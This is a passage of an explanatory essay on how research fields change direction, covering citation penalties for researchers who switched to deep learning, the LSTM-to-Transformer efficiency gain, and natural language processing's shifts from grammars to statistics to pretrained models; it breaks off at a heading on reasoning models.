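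Citation rank is also a doubtful measure of a paper's value when a whole field is shifting to a new approach, because papers on fashionable subjects attract citations whatever their quality. Bao and colleagues tested for this effect by ranking papers only against others on the same topic in the same year, and the penalty shrank by about a fifth. This comparison doesn't rule out that reviewers and authors preferred deep learning to other ways of studying the same topic.

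The study covers only papers accepted by NeurIPS or ICML. The number of researchers from the original group who published there fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, then recovered to 841 in 2022. Some decline was inevitable, because the group includes everyone who had published there by 2012 and many people do so only once. Those who left tended to have published less and been cited less. The penalty is slightly larger if we assume they would have kept their earlier citation ranks, and disappears if we assume their later work had no impact. The second assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the estimated penalty depends on researchers the study couldn't follow.

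Some members of the group may have moved to the new International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Only 65 members submitted papers to the first ICLR, but they were involved in 77 per cent of the papers accepted. Adding ICLR papers to the analysis reduces the penalty from 0.177 to 0.154 percentile points per point of persistence.

The link between persistence and output is less stable. When Bao and colleagues measured persistence by comparing new papers only with those of the previous five years, a difference of one standard deviation was associated with 0.25 more papers a year. With a measure based on 30 broad topics, the figure was only 0.08. Moving does seem to reduce output, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

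### The pivot penalty

Across science as a whole, researchers who move further from their past work are usually cited less, which seems to contradict the result for machine learning. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, analysed tens of millions of papers from 1970 to 2020. They measured a pivot by comparing the journals that a new paper cites with those that the same researcher's papers cited in the previous three years:

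pivot size = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

Here **a** lists how often the new paper cites each journal, and **b** lists the same for the earlier papers. The pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the earlier papers, and 1 if it cites none of the same journals. If the earlier papers cited journals X and Y equally often and the new paper cites Y and Z equally often, the pivot size is 0.5.

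Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was in the top 5 per cent for citations in its field and year. They sorted research into 22 broad fields. When researchers entered a new one, their average pivot size rose from about 0.5 to 0.7, and their chance of writing a high-impact paper fell by about 2 percentage points, a relative drop of roughly 40 per cent. Hill and colleagues found the penalty among younger and older researchers, in small and large teams, and with and without grants.

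To test whether moving to a new area lowers a researcher's impact, they studied researchers who had cited papers that journals later retracted. A retraction makes a line of work less attractive, so it pushes people to move who might otherwise have stayed. Those who had relied on the retracted papers moved further than comparable researchers, and their impact fell. This is better evidence than comparing people who chose to move with people who did not. But a retraction might also make a researcher's existing knowledge less valuable, which would lower later citations even without a move.

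### Why the two results can both be true

The two studies measure different distances. A researcher who replaced support vector machines with neural networks could keep citing much the same conferences, so a measure based on journals might barely detect the change. Hill and colleagues also warn that their measure works poorly in computer science, because databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal and a researcher can therefore appear to pivot just because a year has passed. Hill and colleagues still found the usual penalty in the larger computer science fields, though three small ones were among the ten fields, out of 153, that were exceptions.

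The effect of changing subjects depends on which subject researchers move to, as well as how far it is from their past work. Ordinarily, a new subject is no more promising on average than the old one, and newcomers know less about it than people who have worked on it for years. After 2012, many machine learning researchers who left their past work moved to methods that had begun to improve much faster, and the benefit of better methods could outweigh their inexperience.

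Research on COVID-19 makes it possible to separate these effects. In 2020 scientists from many fields moved to the same urgent subject, yet among papers on COVID-19, those by authors who had moved further did worse. Moving further was therefore a disadvantage even when the new subject was popular. The persistence study has some evidence of this within machine learning. Researchers whose work was already slightly closer than average to deep learning before 2013 had less to learn, and they later published about 0.16 more papers a year than those slightly further away.

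The persistence study may also miss many unsuccessful moves. If someone tried deep learning and both conferences rejected the paper, the attempt would not appear in the data. Hill and colleagues included papers from tens of thousands of journals and conference proceedings, so they could see more of the attempts that ended in obscure publications.

### The cost of retraining for the field

If Bao and colleagues' main estimate is about right, retraining substantially reduced individual researchers' output. Researchers in the middle half of the sample, ranked by how close their earlier work was to deep learning, published about 1.6 papers a year at the two conferences after 2012. Moving ten points further from past work was associated with 0.28 fewer papers a year, or about a sixth of that output. The loss for the whole field would have been smaller if newcomers, including computer scientists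 from other specialities, wrote papers that the original group would otherwise have written.

Even if researchers wrote far fewer papers, progress at the frontier need not have slowed, because very small teams could still advance it. Matthew Zeiler was the only listed member of the team from his company, Clarifai, that won the 2013 ImageNet contest, and another one-person team also beat AlexNet's score. ImageNet errors kept falling quickly while many other researchers were still learning to train neural networks.

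The drawbacks of switching came sooner than the benefits. The citation penalty for persistence was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew to about 0.28 percentile points per point of persistence by 2022. In the years just after AlexNet, a productive researcher who thought only about citations and publications therefore had little reason to switch, even though neural networks already dominated the ImageNet contest.

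## From recurrent networks to the Transformer: how much progress one replacement brought

After 2012 neural networks displaced other methods of machine learning. Until 2017 most neural systems for language, including the translation systems that overtook phrase-based ones, were recurrent networks, which read a text in order. Transformers, which compare all parts of a text with one another, replaced them over the next few years. Researchers can still train both kinds on the same text and count the computation each needs, so they can measure the gain from this replacement by experiment, although most direct comparisons use very small models.

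### How the two designs read

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A recurrent network reads the tokens one at a time and keeps a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from the 1990s, controls this memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. In its usual form the update is

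**c**ₜ = **f**ₜ**c**ₜ₋₁ + **i**ₜ**g**ₜ

where **c**ₜ is the memory after token *t* and **g**ₜ is the new information from that token. The forget gate **f**ₜ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate **i**ₜ sets how much of the new information to add. With a forget gate of 0.9, only about 12 per cent of an entry remains after 20 tokens, whereas a gate close to 1 preserves it almost intact. The network calculates its gates from the current token and from its own output at the previous step, so it can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499. Training an LSTM therefore makes poor use of graphics processors.

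Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017. It keeps the attention that neural translators had added to recurrent networks, but drops the recurrence. For every token it calculates three lists of numbers: a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. The result for token *i* is a weighted average of the values,

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ**v**ⱼ, with αᵢⱼ proportional to exp(**q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of a query. In a language model *j* covers only token *i* and those before it. A token whose key closely matches the query gets a large weight, however far back it is. Within a layer, no position has to wait for another, so during training a graphics processor can handle a whole passage in a few large multiplications. When the finished model writes, it still produces one token at a time.

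Attention takes a lot of computation for long texts. A passage of 1,000 tokens requires about half a million comparisons, and one of 2,000 tokens requires about two million. As *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) explains, the model also has to store data for every earlier token, while a recurrent layer's memory stays the same size.

### A gain that depends on scale

A common way to compare two designs is to ask how much computation each needs for the same performance. If the old method needs *C* operations and the new one needs *C*/*f*(*C*), the compute-equivalent gain is *f*(*C*). Most earlier studies treated the gain as a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, made it a function of *C*, because a new method may help large models more than small ones. Here is an invented example:

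| Performance | Operations, old method | Operations, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Medium | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| High | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 50 |

Someone with a small budget would measure a gain of 2 and might not switch. The new method is the same in every row, and its advantage grows only because people spend more.

Gundlach and colleagues measured performance by loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.5 per cent, and a loss of 4.4 to 1.2 per cent. No model can reach zero, because text is never fully predictable. The researchers estimated the unavoidable part at 1.9 and subtracted it. They then trained models of many sizes on web text and fitted a curve to the best results for each design:

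- LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 / *C*^0.067
- Transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 / *C*^0.093

A tenfold increase in computation removes about 14 per cent of an LSTM's remaining loss and about 19 per cent of a Transformer's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. This ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation. Extending the curves to the budgets typical of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

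The refinements that followed mattered much less. Gundlach and colleagues undid them one at a time in a small Transformer. A newer way of encoding word order made training 1.44 times as efficient and a newer activation function 1.17 times, while the choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent. The largest gain, 1.87 times, came from moving the step that keeps numbers within a steady range. Multiplying the separate estimates for four such changes predicts a combined gain of 3.55 times, but undoing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33 times. The researchers compare undoing a single change to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than a Model T because the parts don't fit. The refinements also barely changed the slope of the curve.

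### Where the 88 per cent comes from

One later change in how developers spent their computation, rather than in the design of the network, did matter more at larger scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most extra computation into larger models. Under their formula, a developer with 100 times as much computation would train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and training text should grow about equally, in this case by roughly ten times each.

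Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to a typical budget of 2023, 1.3 × 10²² operations, and multiplied the gains. Since gains multiply, their logarithms add, and each change's share of the total is its share of the logarithm:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
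| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two changes together give a factor of 352 × 3.7 ≈ 1,300, which is about 88% of the total factor of 3,360 on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 2.6 consists mostly of a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few of many sub-networks work on each token. Gundlach and colleagues took the factor of 2 from other studies. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice until 2022, which nobody can confirm for many models.

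If this is right, most of what looked like a steady flow of inventions was one invention becoming more valuable as budgets grew about fourfold a year. The measured pace also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues found that recent mixture-of-experts models improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, over which their gain is a constant factor of 2. In image recognition, the pace depends on the target accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that the computation needed for 60 per cent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while that needed for 88 per cent halved in under three weeks.

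### The earlier estimate of 22,000

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, had arrived at a much larger total by a different method. They collected published results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, rather than training their own, and fitted a formula in which loss depends on model size, amount of data and date. The date term captured whatever size and data did not explain, and it implied that the computation needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. At a slightly faster pace, one halving every 7.5 months, that computation would fall by a factor of 2^(108/7.5) ≈ 22,000 over nine years.

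Ho and colleagues themselves called this extrapolation naive, because no pair of models in their data showed a gain even half as large. They also gave a wide range for the halving time, from 1.7 to 22.5 months in the later, conference version. At the slow end, nine years would bring only about a 28-fold gain.

Ho and colleagues put the Transformer's own contribution at 7.2 times, and at 9.6 times in the later version. Gundlach and colleagues attribute an estimate of 60 to them, but that seems to be the figure of 61 that Ho and colleagues quoted from a study of translation. So the two groups agree fairly well about the total but disagree strongly about how much of it came from the Transformer.

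The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, explains how this could happen. Suppose everyone switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, Ho's method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms, though the algorithms hadn't changed. A commenter on the essay replied that the method could separate the effect of scale from that of new algorithms if the data contained enough models of equal size from different years. In practice, later models were nearly always larger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a more recent attempt to measure progress from published results, also had too few suitable models to test whether gains depend on scale.

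Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found another problem with the analysis by Ho and colleagues, which assumed that all developers in a given year had equally good algorithms. A company with better algorithms may choose to use less data, which makes additional data appear less useful than it is. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, loss falls with the amount of data according to an exponent of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho's analysis. The estimated rate of progress is divided by this exponent, so it could be about nine times too high.

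The correction applies to the growth rate, not to the total. A growth rate one ninth as high would reduce 22,000 to about 3, which is hard to believe because even the smallest models in the later experiments showed a gain of 7.9. Whitfill calls the figure a first pass and notes that the error could also be in the opposite direction if the companies with the best algorithms also collect the most data. A true rate of 45 per cent a year was estimated as 93 per cent in one of his simulations and as 16.5 per cent in another.

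### How far to trust the experiments

The largest Transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 22,000 estimate, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that gains depend on scale, but describes the method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Small errors in the slopes can greatly change the result over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

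The total has also changed between versions of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930 in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, about twice the newest figure. The share due to the two main changes has been steadier. MIT FutureTech, which carried out the study, reported 91 per cent for an earlier version that extended to 2025. The switch to Transformers therefore probably accounts for most of the measured gain, but the figure of 352 is unreliable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the study as conclusive evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large scales, but experiments of this size cannot establish that conclusively.

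The LSTM also had only one layer. Two layers did worse at every size the researchers tried, so this was not an obvious handicap. But they left out later improvements to the design, and their training method carried errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer could learn from all 128 in a passage. They also found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and note that the field took years to work out how to scale Transformers. Most researchers had left LSTMs before anyone put similar effort into scaling them. Part of the measured difference in slope may therefore be a result of the displacement rather than a reason for it.

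Other features of the comparison favour the LSTM. The passages are only 128 tokens long, which gives attention little chance to use distant information. The comparison also counts operations rather than training time, and an LSTM that needed the same number of operations as a Transformer would take longer to train because it is less suited to graphics processors. A developer in 2018 who cared about time and money would therefore have seen a larger benefit from the Transformer than the compute-equivalent gain indicates.

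Byrnes accepts most of the analysis and thinks that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer, add up to less than a factor of 10. But he was puzzled that the study could account for Ho's whole total without including the inventions that made long texts practical, and he suspected that some of its figures were too high. This objection is weaker against the study's newest version, which falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5 and so leaves room for those inventions. A commenter listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the experiments had not tested. A co-author replied that the study covers only the period up to mid-2023, before many of those techniques appeared.

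*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, argues the opposite, that the study understates how much gains depend on scale, because the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with scale. It cites one estimate of a 7-fold advantage at 10²² operations and another of a 20-fold advantage at 10²⁰. Using 7 instead of 2 in the calculation would raise the total to about 11,800. Changes that depend on scale would then make up 97 per cent of the logarithm of the total, but the Transformer's own share would fall from 72 to 63 per cent.

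Forethought also considers what would have happened if nobody had invented the Transformer in 2017. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer might have beaten an LSTM by a factor of 100, so somebody would probably have noticed. On this view, growing budgets make a better approach harder to overlook, and the replacement was likely to happen eventually. Gundlach and colleagues stress, however, that a method with benefits only at large scale can look unremarkable, or even worse than the old one, to anyone who can afford only small experiments.

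### Recurrent networks return

Later work shows that recurrent networks had not reached their limit by 2017. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTM, a modern recurrent network, with Transformers in 672 training runs. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, and the largest run used 8.5 × 10²² operations, so the comparison reaches the amounts of computation used in 2023 without extrapolation. For the same computation, xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer throughout the range. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply that a plain LSTM would need thousands of times as much computation as a Transformer at the top of that range. The weakness must therefore lie in the older LSTM design, not in recurrence itself.

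The main change was to the gates. In the recurrent layers of the xLSTM that Beck and colleagues tested, the gates depend on the current input but not on the layer's previous output. In simplified form, with **v** for the new information at each step, the memory after three tokens is

**c**₃ = **v**₃ + *f*₃**v**₂ + *f*₃*f*₂**v**₁

A computer can calculate every *f* and **v** first and then work out all the memories together, as it would for a Transformer. The sum is also a weighted combination of earlier values, much like attention. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that linear attention, a simplified form whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, can be written as a recurrent network. State-space models such as Mamba, another family of recurrent designs, likewise update a memory of fixed size. The revived recurrent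 networks have thus absorbed a good deal from the Transformer, and the xLSTM models also alternate their recurrent layers with the same kind of processing layers that Transformers use.

Beck and colleagues' result has limits. They measured only loss, and they compared xLSTM with ordinary Transformers rather than mixture-of-experts models. Three of the five authors, including Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM. Loss is an average over all tokens, so it can hide a failure to retrieve one fact from much earlier in a text. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found such a weakness in models that mixed linear and full attention in different proportions. Language-modelling scores hardly changed with the mix, but on a recall test, models with no full attention scored between about 0.1 and 0.35, compared with about 0.42 for full attention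 alone. Most designs reached roughly that level once a quarter of their layers used full attention.

Developers have therefore combined recurrent and attention layers, as Alibaba does in Qwen3-Next. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes a model with seven linear (recurrent) layers for each full-attention layer. In its experiments, hybrids consistently had a lower loss than pure-attention models for the same amount of computation. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that linear layers handle stored knowledge and the last few words, while attention retrieves anything more than a few hundred tokens back. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that linear layers also contribute to retrieval by constructing the query that attention uses.

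*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model with recurrent ones. The hybrid matched the original on a broad test of knowledge after training on 49 per cent fewer tokens, a nearly twofold gain in data efficiency. The replaced layers used a restricted form of attention, so the gain over full attention might be different.

A factor of 2 is more than the gain from any single refinement that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so giving up on recurrence almost completely would have been a mistake. But it is small compared with what the field gained by switching. They calculate an average rate of progress of 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023, so a factor of 2 equals about one year of progress. Even that probably overstates what the field lost by neglecting recurrent networks after 2017, since the versions that now work well depend on ideas from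 research on attention.

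## Natural language processing: research problems that vanished

Natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, changed its main approach three times in about thirty years, moving from hand-written grammars to statistics after 1988, to neural networks in the mid-2010s, and to pretrained Transformers from 2018. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Experiments can estimate how much computation the Transformer saved, but they can't show what happened to the people who were working on something else. The evidence for that comes from an archive of NLP papers going back to the 1960s and two sets of interviews with researchers.

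### From grammars to statistics

In the 1980s most NLP researchers wrote rules. A grammar might state that a singular subject takes a singular verb, and a program would use many such rules to work out a sentence's structure and then its meaning. Statistical methods instead relied on counts of how often words appeared together in a large collection of text. An n-gram model, for example, uses these counts to estimate the probability of the next word from the previous *n* − 1 words.

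*Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, 2008) dated the change by analysing about 12,500 papers from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society. A program grouped words that tend to occur together into topics, estimated how much of each paper belonged to each topic, and averaged the results by year. The share of research on probabilistic models began to rise in 1988. The share on meaning fell steeply between 1978 and 2001, but this decline began ten years before the rise of statistical methods, so they cannot have caused all of it.

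The new methods came largely from outside the field. Six of the ten papers from 1988 that best represent the statistical approach were about speech or had authors who had already published on speech recognition, where engineers had used probabilities for years. Only one of the ten appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

Government money helped statistical methods spread. Between 1989 and 1994 the United States sponsored contests in which teams extracted facts from messages or built systems to answer spoken questions about flights. Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012), in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, followed about 11,000 authors from topic to topic and concluded that researchers moved from the older linguistic subjects to the probabilistic ones by way of these contests. Among authors with at least ten papers, they also measured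 how many published in both of two successive three-year periods. This overlap jumped when the contests began, so there is no sign that the turn to statistics drove established researchers out in large numbers. However, the overlap also includes newcomers who kept publishing, so it could rise even if some veterans left.

### Church's pendulum

Kenneth Church of AT&T Bell Labs wrote one of the influential statistical papers of 1988 but later worried that the change had gone too far. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, recalls that he and his allies had wanted only "a seat at the table". The field had been struggling with problems that were too hard, funders had lost patience, and large collections of text had become available. Church's group therefore proposed to solve easier problems first, such as labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. Two colleagues independently counted the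 papers at ACL meetings and found a dramatic rise in statistical work. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, write that very few papers were statistical in 1990 but nearly all were a decade later.

Earlier critics had pointed out the limits of these methods. In the sentence "The keys to the old wooden cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with "keys", but an n-gram model that uses only the previous two words predicts "is" after "wooden cabinet". The linguist Noam Chomsky raised this kind of objection in the 1950s. He also proved that no method with a fixed amount of memory can handle clauses nested inside one another to any depth, so the hidden Markov models used in speech recognition can't either.

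Church found the perceptron's old difficulty with "exclusive or" in comments that AT&T's telephone operators had collected. A loaded term such as "Mickey Mouse" was good news for AT&T if it described a competitor and bad if it described AT&T. The popular classifiers could not represent this because they added up the evidence from each word separately, and their designers mostly ignored such terms.

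Church complained that students no longer heard these arguments. None of three leading textbooks mentioned John Pierce, whose 1966 report led to deep cuts in American funding for machine translation, and only one briefly described Minsky and Papert's criticism of perceptrons. Students could graduate knowing a great deal about statistical translation without having heard of Greenberg's universals, a well-known list of patterns that languages share. Church thought they would need such linguistic knowledge once the easy problems ran out.

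Empiricism, Church's term for learning from data, had been in fashion in the 1950s and again in the 1990s, with rationalism, based on logic and linguistic theory, in between. He therefore suggested that rationalism might return in the 2010s. He based this forecast on very few changes of fashion, and admitted that he had drawn the curve showing them to make a point rather than fitted it to data.

A new generation did rebel, but it turned to neural networks. Church and Liberman call this turn unexpected, and regret the pendulum image because researchers can often combine approaches that seem opposed. Church had been right about the limits of the statistical methods, but wrong about what would overcome them. Hidden layers can represent "exclusive or", and attention can connect "keys" with "are" however many words separate them, and neither required the linguistics that the textbooks had dropped.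 *First Tragedy, then Parse* adds that years of research on syntax and meaning in statistical translation led to no lasting inventions.

This is evidence against Church's choice of subjects, but not against teaching older ideas. The neglected ideas that turned out to matter were neural networks and representing texts as lists of numbers, which Gerard Salton kept studying when it was unfashionable. Church and Liberman still recommend a broad education, arguing that nobody knows which topics will matter next. They report that courses keep dropping older topics to make room for current methods. They also thought the field was ready for another change, towards some mixture of logic, probability and neural networks, but the next big event, ChatGPT, took it further in the direction it was already going.

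### BERT, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Neural networks became widely used in NLP around 2015. Christopher Manning, then president of the ACL, tried to reassure his colleagues in an address that appears in Nautilus' *Last Words* (2017). He pointed out that the gains in language had so far been more modest than in speech and vision, and argued that the field's real subject was the problems of language, which would remain whatever method of machine learning was best. Seven years later, many of those problems were no longer research topics.

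This happened in three steps. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a pretrained Transformer that anyone could download and adapt to a particular task with a little extra training. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in June 2020, was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor and could take on a new task from a few lines of instructions. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI put a similar model into a public chatbot, ChatGPT. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about how they experienced these changes.

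Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. That would be sixty times faster, but it was one professor's first impression, and reproducing a known result is easier than getting it the first time. Those students had already finished, but others were in the middle of their dissertations when ChatGPT appeared and had to change direction. Some formed support groups.

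Thomas McCoy of Yale said that researchers quite often lose a single project to a competitor, but that ChatGPT eliminated "entire types of research". Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that many problems people were working on disappeared in a day. At a major conference the following week, someone asked whether it would be the last NLP conference. Christopher Potts of Stanford used to concentrate on deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion, much the same problem as with AT&T's comments. He now considers that problem peripheral.

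Companies changed course too. Researchers at Hugging Face, which distributes AI models and software, had mostly chosen their own projects. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Nazneen Rajani, who worked there, learned from her manager that the company had dismissed some of the research team. The rest would work either on pretraining or on post-training, which turns a pretrained model into one that follows instructions.

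The people in these stories suffered real losses, but the field may not have. McCoy said that some research was no longer interesting and some was no longer practical for academics, and these affect progress differently. If a new model already does a task better than the older methods, abandoning work on those methods does not hold back the frontier. A student who gives up a five-year project in its third year saves two years of pointless work.

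Academics may drop a problem before anyone has solved it, because they can't afford the research or can't get access to the system. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen considered building another benchmark but stopped seeing the point, because OpenAI kept GPT-3's code private and testing it seemed to her like testing a product for free. There was still plenty to find out. In late 2023 Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, showed that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, did very badly with three- or four-digit numbers.

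### What recurred and what was new

In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) studied the same period more systematically. They interviewed 26 researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023, 69 per cent from universities and the rest from industry. They labelled the themes in each interview and used the ACL's archive to check whether the changes interviewees described had occurred.

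Many interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an influential paper, a wave of researchers applies the new method to one task after another. Gururaja and colleagues call this phase "exploit". The work is easy to publish and often highly cited, but it has low status. Once the obvious applications have run out, researchers begin to "explore", looking for the method's flaws and trying new designs until one starts the next cycle. If this is right, some of the narrowing that follows a breakthrough is temporary.

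The researchers disagreed about where larger models belong in the cycle. Several saw scaling up as exploitation, because it was a reliable recipe that anyone with enough hardware could follow. A minority thought it was exploration, because the largest models were hard to build and showed abilities that nobody had expected.

Researchers agreed more about what was new. In 2021, 46.7 per cent of the papers in the ACL's archive cited BERT. Only two other papers had ever passed 20 per cent in a single year: the original Transformer paper, with 27 per cent in 2021, and one on an earlier way of representing words, with 21 per cent in 2019. Citing BERT doesn't prove that a paper used the model. Almost all ACL papers had been statistical by about 2000, so near-total agreement on a general approach was not new. But research groups then often wrote their own software, whereas after 2018 many built on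 the same trained model and the same company's library.

Sharing these tools saved a lot of time. One participant said new students used to need six months to get started and now needed a few weeks. Sharing the tools also made unusual research relatively more work, because anyone whose idea did not fit them had to build everything from scratch. Gururaja and colleagues call this a software lottery, after Hooker's hardware lottery. One participant complained that when everybody adopts a single approach, "everything else gets abandoned".

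Benchmarks also stopped being useful sooner. Researchers spent about 20 years improving scores on part-of-speech tagging, the word-labelling task that Church's generation had started with, but newer benchmarks lasted a few years or even months. Some participants spoke of "solving NLP". When the interviewers asked what that meant, most replied that one could solve a dataset but rarely, if ever, a problem. A research topic can therefore vanish because its benchmark no longer separates good systems from better ones, even though the underlying problem is unsolved.

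Both sets of interviews have gaps. Gururaja and colleagues spoke mostly to people in North America, and only to those with at least three publications in the field, so they missed people who gave up early. Their interviews also began just as ChatGPT came out, when it was too early to tell which losses would last.

### The crisis of 2005

*First Tragedy, then Parse*, by Naomi Saphra and three colleagues, argues that NLP had been through something similar. At a conference in 2005, Franz Och of Google showed how translation improved as his team trained an n-gram language model on more text. The largest version used over a trillion words and more than a thousand processor cores. A co-author who was in the audience remembers students fearing for their dissertations and professors for their grant applications.

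Translation research survived several years in which commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English. In 2013 an academic group won convincingly with modest hardware and an efficient program for building n-gram models, closing a gap that had lasted eight years. Google's success was a milder shock than ChatGPT because it affected one subject and came from enlarging a component that other researchers already used, so most of what they knew was still useful.

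Saphra and colleagues draw several lessons from this, some of which have held up better than others. The most hopeful is that differences in computing power are temporary. Individual models do soon become affordable. Many small laboratories thought BERT was out of reach when it appeared, but by 2021 it ran on a laptop. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMo, a language model fully open to outside researchers.

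But academics caught up after 2005 partly because Google stopped extending its lead. Each further improvement in quality required twice as much text, so well-funded groups looked for quicker gains elsewhere. LLM developers, by contrast, have increased their computation roughly fourfold a year. Under Moore's law, a laboratory with a fixed budget gets twice as much computing power every two years, or about 1.4 times as much each year. The gap therefore grows by a factor of 4/1.4 ≈ 2.8 a year, or about 4,000 over eight years. Parity would require the leaders to slow down, or everyone else to find much more efficient methods.

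The lesson that evaluation is a bottleneck has held up better. Saphra and colleagues warned that automatic scores become less reliable as the remaining errors become subtler. The disagreement between automatic and human rankings in the 2025 translation contest is consistent with that warning.

The advice to work on problems with little data, such as translation for neglected languages, has had mixed results. These problems still matter, but Tencent's translation tests suggest that LLMs can displace older approaches to them too. But the tests covered only 64 languages with less text, out of an estimated 7,000 worldwide.

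### Wasted work, reused work and freed talent

Nobody can measure how much work was wasted. Counts of papers show where attention went, but not what the abandoned projects would have achieved, and researchers seldom publish projects they have dropped. The interviews provide examples but no total. Research on syntax in statistical translation is the clearest case of a dead end, but even it often improved translation when data were scarce, and Saphra and colleagues note that many people built lasting careers in areas that are now forgotten.

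Reused work is easier to trace, and it can be very valuable. The Transformer's attention mechanism came from neural translation, so estimates of how much computation the Transformer saves give some idea of how valuable attention was. Attention accounts for only part of that saving, but there is not even a rough estimate of the value of any other contribution from the older research.

Some ideas were not reused for years. In 2006 a group built a neural language model into a statistical translation system, but the approach attracted little interest until a prize-winning paper took it up in 2014. Datasets also outlasted the methods they were made for. Researchers assembled collections such as Europarl to provide examples for statistical translation, and later systems could learn from them too. The value of a dataset is harder to express as a single factor, since many systems use it for different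 purposes.

The movement of researchers is the effect that matters most for other problems, and the best count of it comes from the earlier period. Anderson and colleagues found that half of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in the archive in 1989 were speech researchers. After the government contests ended, 16 of these 25 never published at an ACL conference again, while 9 stayed, mostly by moving from speech to language. But the 16 left when a source of funding ended, not because a better method had replaced theirs, and some may have gone back to publishing at speech conferences.

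The evidence since 2018 is limited to individual cases. Of the 19 people Quanta Magazine interviewed, Sam Bowman went from New York University to the AI company Anthropic, Julian Michael now works on AI alignment, and Rajani founded a company after helping to reproduce ChatGPT with open data. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India became more interested in models that understand Indian languages and culture without translating from English. These changes may well be better uses of their time, but 19 people cannot represent a field in which 17,829 authors published in 2022.

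Not everyone whose topic vanished moved to a neglected problem. When the same conference met again in December 2023, its halls were full of work on prompting and evaluating language models. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania who attended, had the impression that there were more people there than good ideas.

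## Reasoning models and pretraining since 2024: when the older method keeps improving

The models that took over so many NLP topics owed most of their ability to pretraining. From late 2024, AI companies turned their attention to a second method, reinforcement learning, which quickly improved the most capable models. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so its success did not make pretraining redundant, although pretraining had seemed about to be overtaken.

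### Training models to reason

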